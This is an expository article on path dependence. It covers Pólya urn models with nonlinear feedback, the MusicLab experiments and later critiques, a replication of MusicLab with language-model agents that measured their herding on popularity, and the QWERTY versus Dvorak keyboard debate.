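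Later shocks limit prediction however precisely the starting point is measured. *Final state sensitivity in noisy chaotic scattering* (2021) reports that when a system is subject to random noise, the outcome from some starting points remains uncertain even if the observer knows those points exactly. Pólya's urn is an extreme case, because all of its uncertainty comes from the draws. The breakdowns in Arthur's race count as hidden initial conditions if the wear on the old machines already determines them, and as later shocks if they depend on accidents that haven't happened yet.

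### Before and after the lead

Waiting often makes a path-dependent outcome easier to predict. In a process that Page calls a Cascade, an urn holds one maroon ball and one brown ball, and whoever draws a ball puts it back. When the same colour has come up three times in a row, that colour wins and someone removes the other for good. This takes seven draws on average. Maroon has a 50% chance of winning before the first draw, 57% after one maroon draw, 71% after two in a row, and 100% after three.

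A claim that an outcome was unpredictable has to specify when the forecast was made, because the same process can become predictable as it unfolds. Here, a forecaster can't predict the outcome before the first draw but can after the third. Similarly, in Arthur's race with both barriers at 20, a technology that is 18 adopters ahead has a 95% chance of winning.

Three questions give a quick test of whether a case defeats prediction:

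1. **How many end states are there?** Count them at the level of detail that matters, such as who wins. If there is only one, the outcome is predictable in the long run, though the long run may be too far away to be useful.
2. **How late does the sorting happen?** If early events settle the winner, forecasts will be poor at first and good soon afterwards. If the winner can still change at any time, they will stay poor, unless one side has a large advantage.
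3. **What can the forecaster observe?** Ask whether she can see the things that do the sorting, whether she can measure them accurately enough, and whether they have happened yet.

Before the first public railways, nobody had reason to think that track gauge would depend on Stephenson's early job. A few decades later, a forecaster could usually predict the gauge of a planned line by checking which lines it would connect to.

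## How large an advantage must be to overcome an early lead

In Arthur's race between two technologies, a lead had no effect on anyone's choice until it reached 20 adopters, after which everyone chose the leader. Popularity usually has a more gradual effect. A technology with twice as many users as its rival may be only somewhat more likely to attract the next user.

Mathematicians model this with an urn whose feedback can be weak or strong. Adopters arrive one at a time. An option that already has k adopters has a weight of

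α × k^β,

and the next adopter chooses it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. The number α is the option's attractiveness apart from its popularity. If two options have equally many adopters and one has twice the α of the other, the next adopter is twice as likely to choose it. That ratio is its intrinsic advantage.

The feedback exponent β sets how much existing adopters affect the next choice. At β = 0, they have no effect. At β = 1, with equally attractive options, the model is Pólya's urn. At β = 2, an option with three times as many adopters as an equally attractive rival is nine times as likely to get the next adopter.

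### From weak to strong feedback

Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, worked out the long-run result for each strength of feedback. When the options differ in attractiveness, it looks like this:

| Feedback | Long-run result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | Every option keeps a fixed share | Intrinsic advantage |
| β = 1 | The most attractive option's share approaches 100% | Intrinsic advantage |
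| β above 1 | One option wins every adopter from some point on | Advantage, initial lead and luck |
| Exponential | One option wins every adopter, usually from the start | Initial lead, if the starting numbers are large |

When β is below 1, early events don't affect an option's long-run share, which is proportional to α^(1/(1−β)). Feedback still magnifies small differences in quality. If A is 10% more attractive than B, it ends up with 52% of the market at β = 0, 55% at β = 0.5 and 72% at β = 0.9.

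If the options are equally attractive, accidents can still decide which option is ahead. Both shares then approach one half, but for β between 0.5 and 1, one option eventually takes a permanent but proportionally tiny lead. At β = 0.5 or below, the lead keeps changing hands forever, though each change may take a long time. In *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, Oliveira calculated how long an option that starts behind takes to overtake the other. At β = 0.25, starting with ten times as many adopters makes the wait roughly a thousand times as long.

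At β = 1, even the slightest intrinsic advantage wins with probability one, but it can take a very long time. Suppose B has nine times as many adopters as A, and A is 10% more attractive. A will eventually have almost the whole market, but if both start with large numbers of adopters, A won't draw level until the market is about six billion times its initial size. For any practical forecast, B's early lead therefore decides the outcome.

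With exponential feedback, an option's intrinsic advantage stops mattering. Suppose each new adopter doubles an option's weight. A lead of ten adopters then multiplies its relative weight by 1,024, which outweighs a thousandfold intrinsic advantage. Once the options have thousands of adopters each, nearly any lead is larger than ten. The leader often wins every later adopter. This happens in about 68% of races in an example from Gottfried and Grosskinsky, where three equally attractive options have 6, 4 and 4 adopters and each adopter multiplies an option's weight by about 2.7.

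### The threshold

Between those extremes, when β is above 1 but the feedback is not exponential, a lead and an advantage can offset each other. Any option might win if the race starts with a handful of adopters. If it starts from large numbers, the winner is nearly certain, and Gottfried and Grosskinsky give a condition that identifies it. For two options, the one that is behind wins if

advantage ratio > (lead ratio)^(β − 1).

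At β = 2, an option has to be more than three times as attractive as the leader to overcome a 3:1 lead. At β = 1.5, it can overcome a 4:1 lead if it is more than twice as attractive.

| Leader's lead | β = 1.1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |
| 4:1 | 1.15 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10:1 | 1.26 | 3.16 | 10 | 100 |
| 100:1 | 1.58 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

The table shows the advantage that the trailing option has to exceed. At β = 1.1, being 60% better is enough to beat a competitor a hundred times as large, but at β = 3 the same lead is practically unbeatable.

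The threshold is the advantage at which the trailing option's share stops falling and starts to rise. Suppose β = 2, the leader has 300 adopters, and its rival has 100 but is four times as attractive. The leader's weight is 300² = 90,000 and the rival's is 4 × 100² = 40,000, so the rival gets 31% of new adopters. That is more than its current 25% of the market, so its share rises, which draws still more adopters. The rival is therefore almost certain to take the whole market, even though most newcomers still choose the leader. With an advantage of exactly three, it would get 25% of new adopters and its share would stay the same.

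### Explosion times

The proof uses a trick, usually credited to the statistician Herman Rubin, that replaces one race with two independent clocks. The time until an option with k adopters gets its next one is random, with an average of 1/(α × k^β). These waiting times are memoryless, meaning that the time already elapsed doesn't affect the time remaining. An option with a weight of 3 therefore gets its next adopter before an option with a weight of 1 three times out of four, as in the urn. The order in which adopters arrive has the same statistics as before, but each option now grows independently of the other.

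To go from x adopters to infinitely many, an option needs on average

1/(α × x^β) + 1/(α × (x+1)^β) + 1/(α × (x+2)^β) + …

If β is 1 or less, this sum is infinite, and both options go on gaining adopters forever. If β is above 1, the waits shrink so fast that the sum is finite, and for large x it is close to

x^(1−β) / (α × (β − 1)).

Each option gains infinitely many adopters within a finite time, called its explosion time. The option with the earlier explosion time wins, because any adopter its rival would gain after that time would come after infinitely many others and so would never be reached.

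In the example with 300 adopters against 100, the leader's average explosion time is about 1/300, or 0.0033. The rival's is about 1/(4 × 100), or 0.0025, so on average the rival explodes first. The threshold rule comes from requiring the rival's average time to be smaller than the leader's.

The option with the shorter average explosion time wins reliably only if actual times stay close to their averages. At β = 2, an explosion time typically differs from its average by about 6% if the option starts with 100 adopters, and by 0.6% if it starts with 10,000. The rival with a fourfold advantage wins virtually every race when it starts with 100 adopters against 300, but only about 89% of races when it starts with 10 against 30.

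### How much room is left for luck

Equally attractive options show how much a small lead is worth. Michael Mitzenmacher and Joel Spencer calculated this in a draft of *A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes*, which they published with Roberto Oliveira in 2004. If one option starts with a + d adopters and the other with a − d, the leader's chance of taking the market is approximately

Φ(d × √((4β − 2)/a)),

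where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. At β = 2, a start of 610 against 590 gives Φ(1), so the leader wins about 84% of the time. With the same start, its chance is about 90% at β = 3. At β = 1, where neither option takes everything, it has about a 72% chance of ending up with the larger share.

The formula is for large numbers of adopters, but it works well for 200. For β = 2, Mitzenmacher and Spencer computed that a side starting with 104 adopters against 96 wins 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% from the formula. A side starting with 110 against 90 wins 99.3% of the time.

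As a market grows, a smaller percentage lead is enough to make an option the likely winner. At β = 2, an option has an 84% chance of winning if it leads the average by 10 adopters (1.7%) when the average is 600, or by 100 adopters (0.17%) when the average is 60,000. The second case is a split of 60,100 to 59,900, which most observers would call a tie. Oliveira and Spencer proved in *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* that, for a given minority share, the chance of a comeback shrinks exponentially with the number of adopters at the start. An option with 45% of the market has a 0.7% chance of a comeback if there are 200 adopters, and about a 0.03% chance if there are 400.

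A small advantage also makes the winner predictable only when both sides start with many adopters. Suppose A is 10% more attractive than B, β is 2, and the two start level. A wins about 64% of the time if each starts with 10 adopters, 88% if each starts with 100, and more than 99.9% if each starts with 1,000, because chance has most of its effect while there are few adopters.

Close races can stay close for a long time. Oliveira's *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* examines how long one of two equally attractive options takes to pull clearly ahead. The chance that the race is still close after n adopters falls in proportion to n^(1−β). At β = 1.5, the market has to grow a hundredfold before that chance falls to a tenth. In a large market, though, a clear leader rarely falls back. An option that starts with 52% of the adopters will very probably never drop to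 51%.

### When one side's feedback is stronger

So far both options have had the same exponent, β. If one technology improves faster with use than the other, its β is higher.

Suppose an established option has 10,000 adopters and an exponent of 1.5, while a newcomer has an exponent of 2, and α = 1 for both. The leader's average explosion time is 2/√10,000, or 0.02. If the newcomer starts with y adopters, its average explosion time is 1/y, which is shorter than the leader's when y is more than 50. So a newcomer with just over 50 adopters is more likely than not to overtake a leader with 10,000. It wins about 57% of the time with 51 adopters and about 99% of the time with 60, but nearly always loses with 40.

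To overtake the leader, the newcomer needs about half the square root of the leader's count, so 500 adopters are enough against a million. This follows from a theorem that Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote, which applies to any two exponents above 1. The newcomer's advantage is much smaller when the exponents are closer together. If the leader's exponent is 1.9 and the newcomer's is 2, the newcomer needs about 3,600 adopters to beat 10,000.

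A newcomer can catch up with the leader even if its market share falls at first. One that starts with 60 adopters has 0.6% of the market but initially attracts only 0.36% of new adopters, so its share shrinks. If both sides grow at their average rates, the newcomer has only about 300 adopters when the leader reaches 90,000. Its share then starts to rise, and it draws level when each has about 360,000. For most of that time, extrapolating from market shares would have led to the wrong prediction that the newcomer would fail.

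The size of the intrinsic advantage still matters here. With an exponent of 2 instead of 1.5, the newcomer would be 100 times as attractive if both options had 10,000 adopters. It wins because it becomes that attractive if it grows, and because 60 adopters are enough for it to start growing.

### A small bias and a distant barrier

In a race with barriers, like Arthur's, a small bias in who arrives strongly affects which side wins if the barriers are far away. Suppose each newcomer adds 1 to A's lead with probability p and subtracts 1 with probability q = 1 − p, and the first side to get b ahead locks in the market.

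Take any sequence of arrivals that ends with A ahead by b, and swap every arrival for its opposite. The result is a sequence that ends with B ahead by b. The original has b more steps in A's favour than against it, so it is (p/q)^b times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every pair of sequences, so A's odds of winning are (p/q)^b to 1, and its probability of winning is

1/(1 + (q/p)^b).

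When p = 0.5, this is one half, as in the unbiased walk. When p = 0.55, it depends heavily on b:

| Lead needed for lock-in | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

A bias of 55 to 45 hardly shows in a short stretch of arrivals, but with barriers at b = 20 the favoured side wins nearly every race. When the bias is smaller, the barriers must be farther out for the favoured side to win as reliably. With p = 0.51, it wins 69% of the time at b = 20 and 98% at b = 100.

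The same intrinsic advantage can leave the winner unpredictable if a market locks in early, but make the better option almost certain to win if the market locks in late. Anyone who wants to help the better option therefore has a reason to delay lock-in, in addition to the more obvious choice of paying to increase its advantage.

### What the model leaves out

All of these results describe a market that keeps growing for as long as necessary. Iyer (2024), in *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes*, points out that in many applications the total is capped, for example by the amount of wealth that exists. A cap can change the winner. If only 100,000 people ever buy either product, the newcomer with 60 adopters and the higher exponent finishes with about 0.3% of the market, although it would have won a larger one. Iyer also questions the assumption that waiting times are memoryless,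 and found conditions under which one side still wins everything without it, but only for equally good competitors.

Markets also rarely behave like a single urn. Suppose two countries each have their own market, and with some probability a buyer looks at the combined total instead of the local one. When β is above 1 and this probability is low enough, each country can settle on a different option. *The phase transition for domination in two interacting urns with power reinforcement* (2026) describes a proof of this, which disproves mathematicians' earlier conjecture that one option would take both markets however low the probability, as long as it was above zero.

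Feedback can also produce a lasting leader without a monopoly. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) discusses buyers who each ask three randomly chosen earlier buyers what they use. If each buyer follows the majority with a probability above 5/6, an even split becomes unstable and one option pulls ahead. At a probability of 90%, the market settles at about 85% to 15%, and chance determines which option gets the larger share.

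In the basic urn, an option's weight also depends only on its own adopters, and α never changes. The model therefore doesn't fit a company that cuts its prices when it falls behind, or an army that destroys its enemy's factories.

### Measuring the exponent

To use the threshold rule on a real case, a forecaster needs to know β. Gottfried and Grosskinsky say that feedback functions can barely be measured in real systems, and compare them to the utility functions of economics. Suppose a product has three times as many users as its only rival and wins 90% of new customers. Its weight must be nine times its rival's, but very different combinations of feedback and quality would produce that:

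| Explanation | Share of new customers at a 3:1 lead | Share of new customers if level | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, equally good | 90% | 50% | It takes everything because it got ahead |
| β = 1, three times as good | 90% | 75% | It takes nearly everything because it is better |
| β = 0, nine times as good | 90% | 90% | It levels off at 90% because it is better |

Watching how new customers choose as the lead changes can separate the effect of the lead from that of an intrinsic advantage. In the model, the leader's odds of winning the next customer equal the advantage ratio times the lead ratio to the power β. Plotted against the lead ratio on logarithmic scales, these odds form a straight line with slope β. The line's height at a lead of 1:1 gives the intrinsic advantage.

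Real markets seldom provide enough points to draw that line. Franchini shows how to recover an urn's feedback from the path its shares take, but only for the range of shares it has passed through. If a market has settled at 90%, we can learn only that about 90% of new customers choose the leader. Noisy data need a further statistical step. The products also change as they grow, so a rising share may reflect a better product as well as a larger lead. Rerunning the same market from zero would help separate the two by showing how the same product does with different leads.

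## Experiments that rerun history: MusicLab and its successors

The first Harry Potter book sold millions of copies, although eight publishers had turned it down. Perhaps readers were always going to love it and the publishers misjudged them, or perhaps it got a lucky start and its early sales led to more. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) points out that to find out, one would have to rerun history several times from the day the book was published. Researchers can't do this with a real market, but they can with a small artificial one.

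### Eight worlds with the same songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a music website called MusicLab. The site attracted 14,341 participants between October 2004 and March 2005, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by little-known bands. To check that participants didn't know such bands, Salganik and colleagues asked them about three similar bands and one that didn't exist, Peter on Fire. About 14% said they had heard of Peter on Fire, roughly the same share as for the real bands.

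Participants saw a menu of band names and song titles. They could click on a song to listen to it, had to rate it from one to five stars, and could then download it. The site randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent world, where they saw nothing about other people's choices. Everyone else went to one of eight influence worlds of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with zero downloads, the same songs and the same mix of people.

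The researchers ran the full experiment twice, with different participants. In the grid experiment, the songs appeared in random order, so participants could see popularity only as a number. In the list experiment, the songs appeared in one column with the most downloaded at the top. Popularity influenced listening much more in the list. Participants had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the grid, compared with 7% for a song of average popularity. In the list, the figures were almost 50% and 5%.

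Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share, meaning its share of all downloads in its world. They measured two things about these shares:

- **Inequality** is the Gini coefficient, the average gap in market share between two songs, scaled so that 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean that one song has nearly everything.
- **Unpredictability** is the average gap between the same song's market shares in two different worlds. With eight worlds there are 28 pairs to compare, and the final figure is an average over all 48 songs.

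The independent condition had only one world, so they randomly split its roughly 1,400 participants into two halves, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) lists the unpredictability figures below.

| | Grid, independent | Grid, influence | List, independent | List, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
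| Inequality | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

With 48 songs, the average market share is 2.1%. In the list experiment, a song's share typically differed by 1.3 percentage points between influence worlds, more than half that average. The independent figures are about what sampling noise would produce with this many downloads. In both experiments, success was clearly more unpredictable when people could see the counts. The evidence that the list made it more unpredictable than the grid did is a little weaker (p ≈ 0.06).

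Chance had limits, though, since the songs that did best in the independent world rarely did badly anywhere and the worst rarely did well. But almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in market share, while songs in the middle varied most in rank.

Salganik and Watts also worked out how much knowing each song's popularity in the independent world would improve a forecast, compared with guessing that every song gets an equal share. In the list experiment, it reduced the error by only 16%. In a third experiment, which used the list with 2,930 older and more international participants, the reduction was 38%. Those participants listened to about twice as many songs each, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. Using an influence world from one of these two experiments to predict one in the other was nearly useless, reducing the error by 2% in one direction and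 increasing it by 3% in the other.

### Turning the chart upside down

MusicLab's songs all started with equal download counts, so any early leads were accidental and mostly small. For *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) created large false leads in an experiment with 12,207 participants. They let the download counts build up, then inverted them in two worlds. The most popular song swapped counts and places with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on.

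For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, because songs that looked popular attracted more downloads. But the very best songs recovered in the long run. The inversion also reduced the total number of downloads, presumably because it steered people towards songs they didn't like.

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt later reanalyzed the data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019). Of the 24 pairs of songs that had swapped places, 20 had given the worse song the higher count, and in all 20 the worse song's lead shrank. Among the later participants, even the song that had fallen from the top of the list to the bottom was again ahead of the song that had replaced it, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

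### Trying a song and keeping it

Krumme and colleagues split the choice of a song into two steps. People first decide what to listen to, and then whether to download it. In their account, the download counts affect only the first step. Their direct evidence for this is weak because it comes from the independent world, where nobody saw any counts. But a model built on this assumption reproduces the measured inequality and unpredictability fairly well.

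The model is a version of Pólya's urn. A song's chance of getting the next listener depends on its position on the screen, the appeal of its title, and its downloads so far. Each song has a fixed chance of being downloaded once someone listens to it. The appeal of the titles works like a starting stock of imaginary downloads divided among the songs. The best-fitting stock was 900 for the grid and 200 for the list. Each influence world ended with roughly 1,000 real downloads, so these outweighed the appeal of the titles after about a fifth of the run in the list, but barely caught up with it by the end in the grid.

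Apart from the effect of position, this is feedback with an exponent of 1, where the best option eventually gets nearly everything, though this may take a very long time. Krumme and colleagues simulated the list experiment for 100,000 listens, 40 times its real length. Inequality rose to 0.69, while unpredictability fell only from 0.012 to about 0.008.

That slow decline doesn't show that the differences between worlds would last forever. Suppose listeners are 10% more likely to download one song than another. With an exponent of 1, and ignoring position, the ratio of the better song's downloads to its rival's rises only about 40% while the better song's downloads grow fortyfold. If it started with half as many downloads as its rival, it would still be behind.

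### Do the wrong leaders last?

Van de Rijt argued that false leads usually disappear. An inferior option keeps its share only if each newcomer chooses it with a probability at least as high as that share. This is the same idea as the threshold for overtaking a leader, stated in terms of newcomers' choices.

For example, suppose that only 15% of people would choose A over B if they couldn't see what others had chosen, but 95% of the early choosers happened to pick A. Newcomers who give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's choices will choose A 55% of the time. That is still a majority, but once there are as many newcomers as early choosers, A's share has fallen to 75%. The next people choose it only 45% of the time, and its share keeps falling towards 15%.

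Many famous demonstrations of conformity turn out to be too weak to keep an error going:

- In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another line. When everyone before them had given the same wrong answer, they gave it too 37% of the time. When just one other person gave the right answer, this fell to 9%.
- In a laboratory game, people guessed which of two urns a ball had come from, after seeing all the earlier guesses. When about 90% of those were wrong, 77% of people guessed wrong too. When about 64% were wrong, 57% did. The slope between these two points, on logarithmic scales, gives a feedback exponent of about 0.6.
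- People were willing to sign a petition 67% of the time if it showed over a million signatures, and 62% of the time if it showed fewer than 100.

None of these experiments ran long enough to show the better option winning, so van de Rijt ran one that did. He recruited 5,068 people online and asked them to choose between two options in each of seven categories, including wallpaper, music, a visual puzzle and imaginary election candidates. Without information about other people, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option, A. He then showed other participants false starting counts of at least 100 for A and at most 9 for B, which gave A about 93% of the apparent choices.

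The first 100 people to see these counts chose A about half the time. People who saw no counts chose A 37% of the time on average, so a lead that began at about 13 to 1 less than doubled the odds of choosing A. That corresponds to a feedback exponent well below 1. As real choices came in, A's lead shrank, and B ended up ahead in all seven categories.

The result covers only pairs in which one option was clearly preferred. Van de Rijt left out five other questions because they had no clear and consistent favourite. If two options are equally good, the crowd has no better one to return to.

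### When people can't see the alternative

Van de Rijt also tested stronger feedback, in which popularity determined what people could choose. Each newcomer got referrals from two randomly selected earlier participants. If those two had chosen different options, the newcomer could pick either. If both had chosen A, the newcomer got A automatically. Newcomers could also see the counts, and A started with the same false lead.

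Let s be A's current share, and let c be the probability that someone with a real choice picks A. Both referrals are for A with probability s², and they differ with probability 2s(1 − s). The next choice is therefore A with probability

s² + 2s(1 − s)c.

This is larger than s exactly when c is above one half. So A's share rises if most people with a real choice prefer A, and falls if most don't. The fall is slow at first. With s at 93% and c at 40%, 92% of newcomers still end up with A.

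In five categories, c was below one half. It was 54% for the election candidates and 55% for a set of environmental proposals, and A locked in for both, although most people who saw no counts preferred B. Both margins are small, and only about 550 people were in this condition, so the number of lock-ins could easily have been different. Because most people never got to choose, A could lock in without their becoming much more conformist.

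Van de Rijt concludes that an inferior option rarely stays dominant just because people can see that it is popular, and that the usual cause is something that keeps them from trying the alternatives, such as limited exposure, or that makes a minority choice less useful, as with Arthur's technologies.

### Who is right about MusicLab?

Salganik and colleagues thought that more participants would probably not have changed their results much, since both of their measures had levelled off by the end. Van de Rijt examined the same worlds and found them still moving towards the ranking in the independent world. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and calculated how closely the songs' ranking in each half matched the independent one. The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds:

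| | Earlier half | Later half | If nobody had seen any counts (later half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| List | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

(The figures are average rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. Even without any social influence the match would be imperfect, because each world had a limited number of downloads.)

Self-correction was nearly complete in the grid, but about half of the original gap remained in the list. Van de Rijt describes self-correction as nearly complete in both experiments.

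The two sides disagree mostly because they measured different things. The 2006 paper measured unpredictability in market shares, counting every download since the start, so early accidents stayed in the totals. Van de Rijt looked at ranks and counted only new downloads. He accepts that social influence made market shares unpredictable. A song could rank first in two worlds but have a much larger share in one.

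Ranks matter more for predicting which song wins. According to van de Rijt, the same song was the most popular in seven of the eight worlds of the list experiment. In the eighth, it lost to a song that was not especially popular anywhere else. That world was the only one of the 16 in which the match got worse. So a forecaster with good data from the independent world could probably have named the likeliest winner, but not the size of its win or the order of the songs in the middle.

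Michael Macy and colleagues published a political version of the experiment in 2019, which produced more consequential reversals. As Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, chance differences in early choices led partisan groups to switch sides on policy issues from one run to the next. When neither party's supporters start with a strong leaning on an issue, a later correction may have little initial leaning to restore.

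### The same experiment with language models

Hashemi and colleagues, including Macy, repeated MusicLab with AI language models in place of people. For each of 13 models, they ran one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 168,480 agents. Eight of the influence worlds showed the counts in a randomly ordered list, and the other eight showed them in a list sorted by popularity.

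Every agent was a fresh copy of the model with an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one. Its recommendations raised the counts the next agent saw.

The researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far an influence world had moved from the model's independent judgment. This is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the songs, where p is a song's share in the influence world and q is its share in the independent world. It is zero when the shares are the same in both worlds. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure with counts alone, and about four times with the sorted list.

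The models' worlds also differed more from each other than people's did. With the sorted list, unpredictability averaged 0.024 across the models, compared with 0.013 for people. Three of the most capable models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people in this condition. With counts alone, none of the 13 models was more predictable than people.

The researchers then tested whether the final shares were closer to the choices of the first 30 agents in the same world or to the independent shares. These are the correlations for the sorted list:

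| Population | With independent shares | With the first 30 choosers |
|---|---|---|
| People (2004–05) | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

(The second column of figures compares the first 30 with everyone who came after them.)

In the worlds populated by Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, later agents almost exactly reproduced whatever the first 30 happened to favour. But when people saw only counts, later choices had a correlation of just 0.32 with those of the first 30, while the final shares had a correlation of 0.74 with the shares from independent choices.

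Self-correction was also unreliable among the models. Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's test to both groups and again found that 15 of the 16 human worlds moved towards the independent ranking. Some model worlds moved towards it and others away, and with the sorted list the average change was close to zero. Longer runs might still have corrected themselves.

More capable models herded less. The correlation between a model's score on a general benchmark and its divergence was −0.85 with the sorted list and −0.55 with counts alone. The researchers expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but they think herding might be worse on harder tasks or among agents that can talk to and pressure each other.

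The comparison with people is rough because the study had no matched human group. The human figures come from teenagers and others who listened to different songs in 2004 and 2005, chose how many to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. The agents only read lyrics. They also had to pick exactly four songs. When they could pick 12, their average divergence with the sorted list fell by more than a third, although the differences between models remained.

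The models may be even more sensitive to popularity, relative to people, than the figures suggest. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, even when the order is random, and most of the models don't. Part of the human response to the sorted list was therefore a response to position rather than popularity.

For most of the models, feedback was clearly strong enough to preserve early accidents for the length of the experiment. This doesn't establish that the exponent was above 1, since early shares also persist in Pólya's urn, where it is exactly 1. The populations were also unusually uniform, because each world contained copies of a single model, which probably responded similarly to the counts despite their invented backgrounds. In van de Rijt's experiments, correction depended on the people who ignored the crowd, and a mixture of different models, or of models and people,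 might contain more participants who ignore it.

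## Did worse technologies win? QWERTY and VHS

Salganik and his colleagues could start eight music markets from zero, but the typewriter and the video recorder each had only one history. Economists have argued for about forty years over whether the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS cassette were worse than the rivals they beat. A forecaster needs to know whether anyone could have named the winners in advance. That is a separate question, because a worse technology can win predictably and chance can decide between two equally good ones.

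### David's account of QWERTY

Christopher Latham Sholes developed the QWERTY layout in the early 1870s with his financial backer, James Densmore. E. Remington and Sons began manufacturing the pair's typewriter in 1873. In a 1985 article, the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY then won largely through lucky timing.

As Puffert summarises the argument, typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people to use them, and beginners learned QWERTY because offices had those machines. This was hard to undo because a typist's training had to match the keyboard, each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and skilled typists could not easily switch to another layout.

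David also thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard layout. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented a rival layout in 1936. A 1944 US Navy report found that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days.

### Testing Dvorak's keyboard

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. They described their search for the Navy report in *Typing Errors*, published in Reason in 1996. Several scholars had cited the report, but none of the major libraries they tried could find it. A copy finally turned up in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse that was the headquarters of Dvorak International. The report named no authors, but Earle Strong, a Pennsylvania State University professor who later tested the keyboards himself, said August Dvorak had run the experiment. Dvorak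 was then the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies, and he owned the keyboard's patent.

Reason describes four studies in which typists switched to Dvorak:

| Study | Typists | Result | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 on Dvorak, 18 on QWERTY | Speed rose 75% on Dvorak and 28% on QWERTY | Unmatched and scored differently |
| US government, 1956 | 10 on Dvorak, 10 on QWERTY | Dvorak typists took over 100 hours to regain their old speed, then improved more slowly than the QWERTY group | Matched for skill |
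| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 on Dvorak | 2.6% faster than before, after 104 hours | None |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Number not given, all on Dvorak | Up to 97.6% of their old speed, after 100 hours | None |

The Navy's figures are close to worthless. Three typists in the QWERTY group scored zero on their first test, so the report measured that group's gain by comparing the average of its first four tests with the average of its last four. For the Dvorak group, it compared only the first and last tests. Averaging the first four tests cut QWERTY's measured gain almost in half. The Dvorak group also had unusual room to improve, because its members had well above average dexterity but started at only 32 words a minute.

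Strong's 1956 test for the General Services Administration, a US government agency, had much better controls but only ten people in each group. The QWERTY typists were also starting a new course, while the Dvorak typists had already done 100 hours, so the QWERTY group may have had easier gains left to make.

All four studies involved retraining people who could already type. Their results can help an employer decide whether to switch layouts, but they don't show which layout is better for beginners, as most typists were in the 1880s. Dvorak's own evidence about beginners was poor because he compared children at the University of Chicago's laboratory school with students at ordinary high schools, and the two groups took different tests and had lessons of different lengths.

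Ergonomic studies give the Dvorak keyboard a small advantage over QWERTY. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (Kay, 2011) lists three studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis that put Dvorak ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimates about 10%. Liebowitz and Margolis saw no clear advantage in the three studies. Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, replied that in ordinary competition a product that is 5% better at its main job should win, unless something blocks it.

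Dvorak may be slightly better than QWERTY even though hardly anyone has a good reason to switch. Suppose retraining on Dvorak takes 100 hours and leaves a typist 5% faster. She then saves three minutes for every hour she types, so she needs about 2,000 hours of typing to make up the time. That is at least a year of full-time work, and if she leaves before then, her employer never recovers the hours spent on retraining. A beginner would get the 5% without retraining, but only if offices already had Dvorak machines.

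### Why QWERTY beat its early rivals

Dvorak's keyboard arrived half a century too late to compete with QWERTY on equal terms. Early on, QWERTY competed with other layouts on machines such as the Hall, the Crandall and the Caligraph, which sold in fairly large numbers.

In one popular story, QWERTY won out because of a single typing contest in Cincinnati on 25 July 1888. Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world, used a Remington to beat a man who was hunting for each key on a Caligraph. Liebowitz and Margolis searched *The New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many such contests, with fast typists on several machines. One example, given in *Reason* magazine, is Thomas Osborne, who typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph in February 1889. McGurrin had won a New York contest in August 1888 with 95.8 words a minute, though the two texts may not have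 been equally hard.

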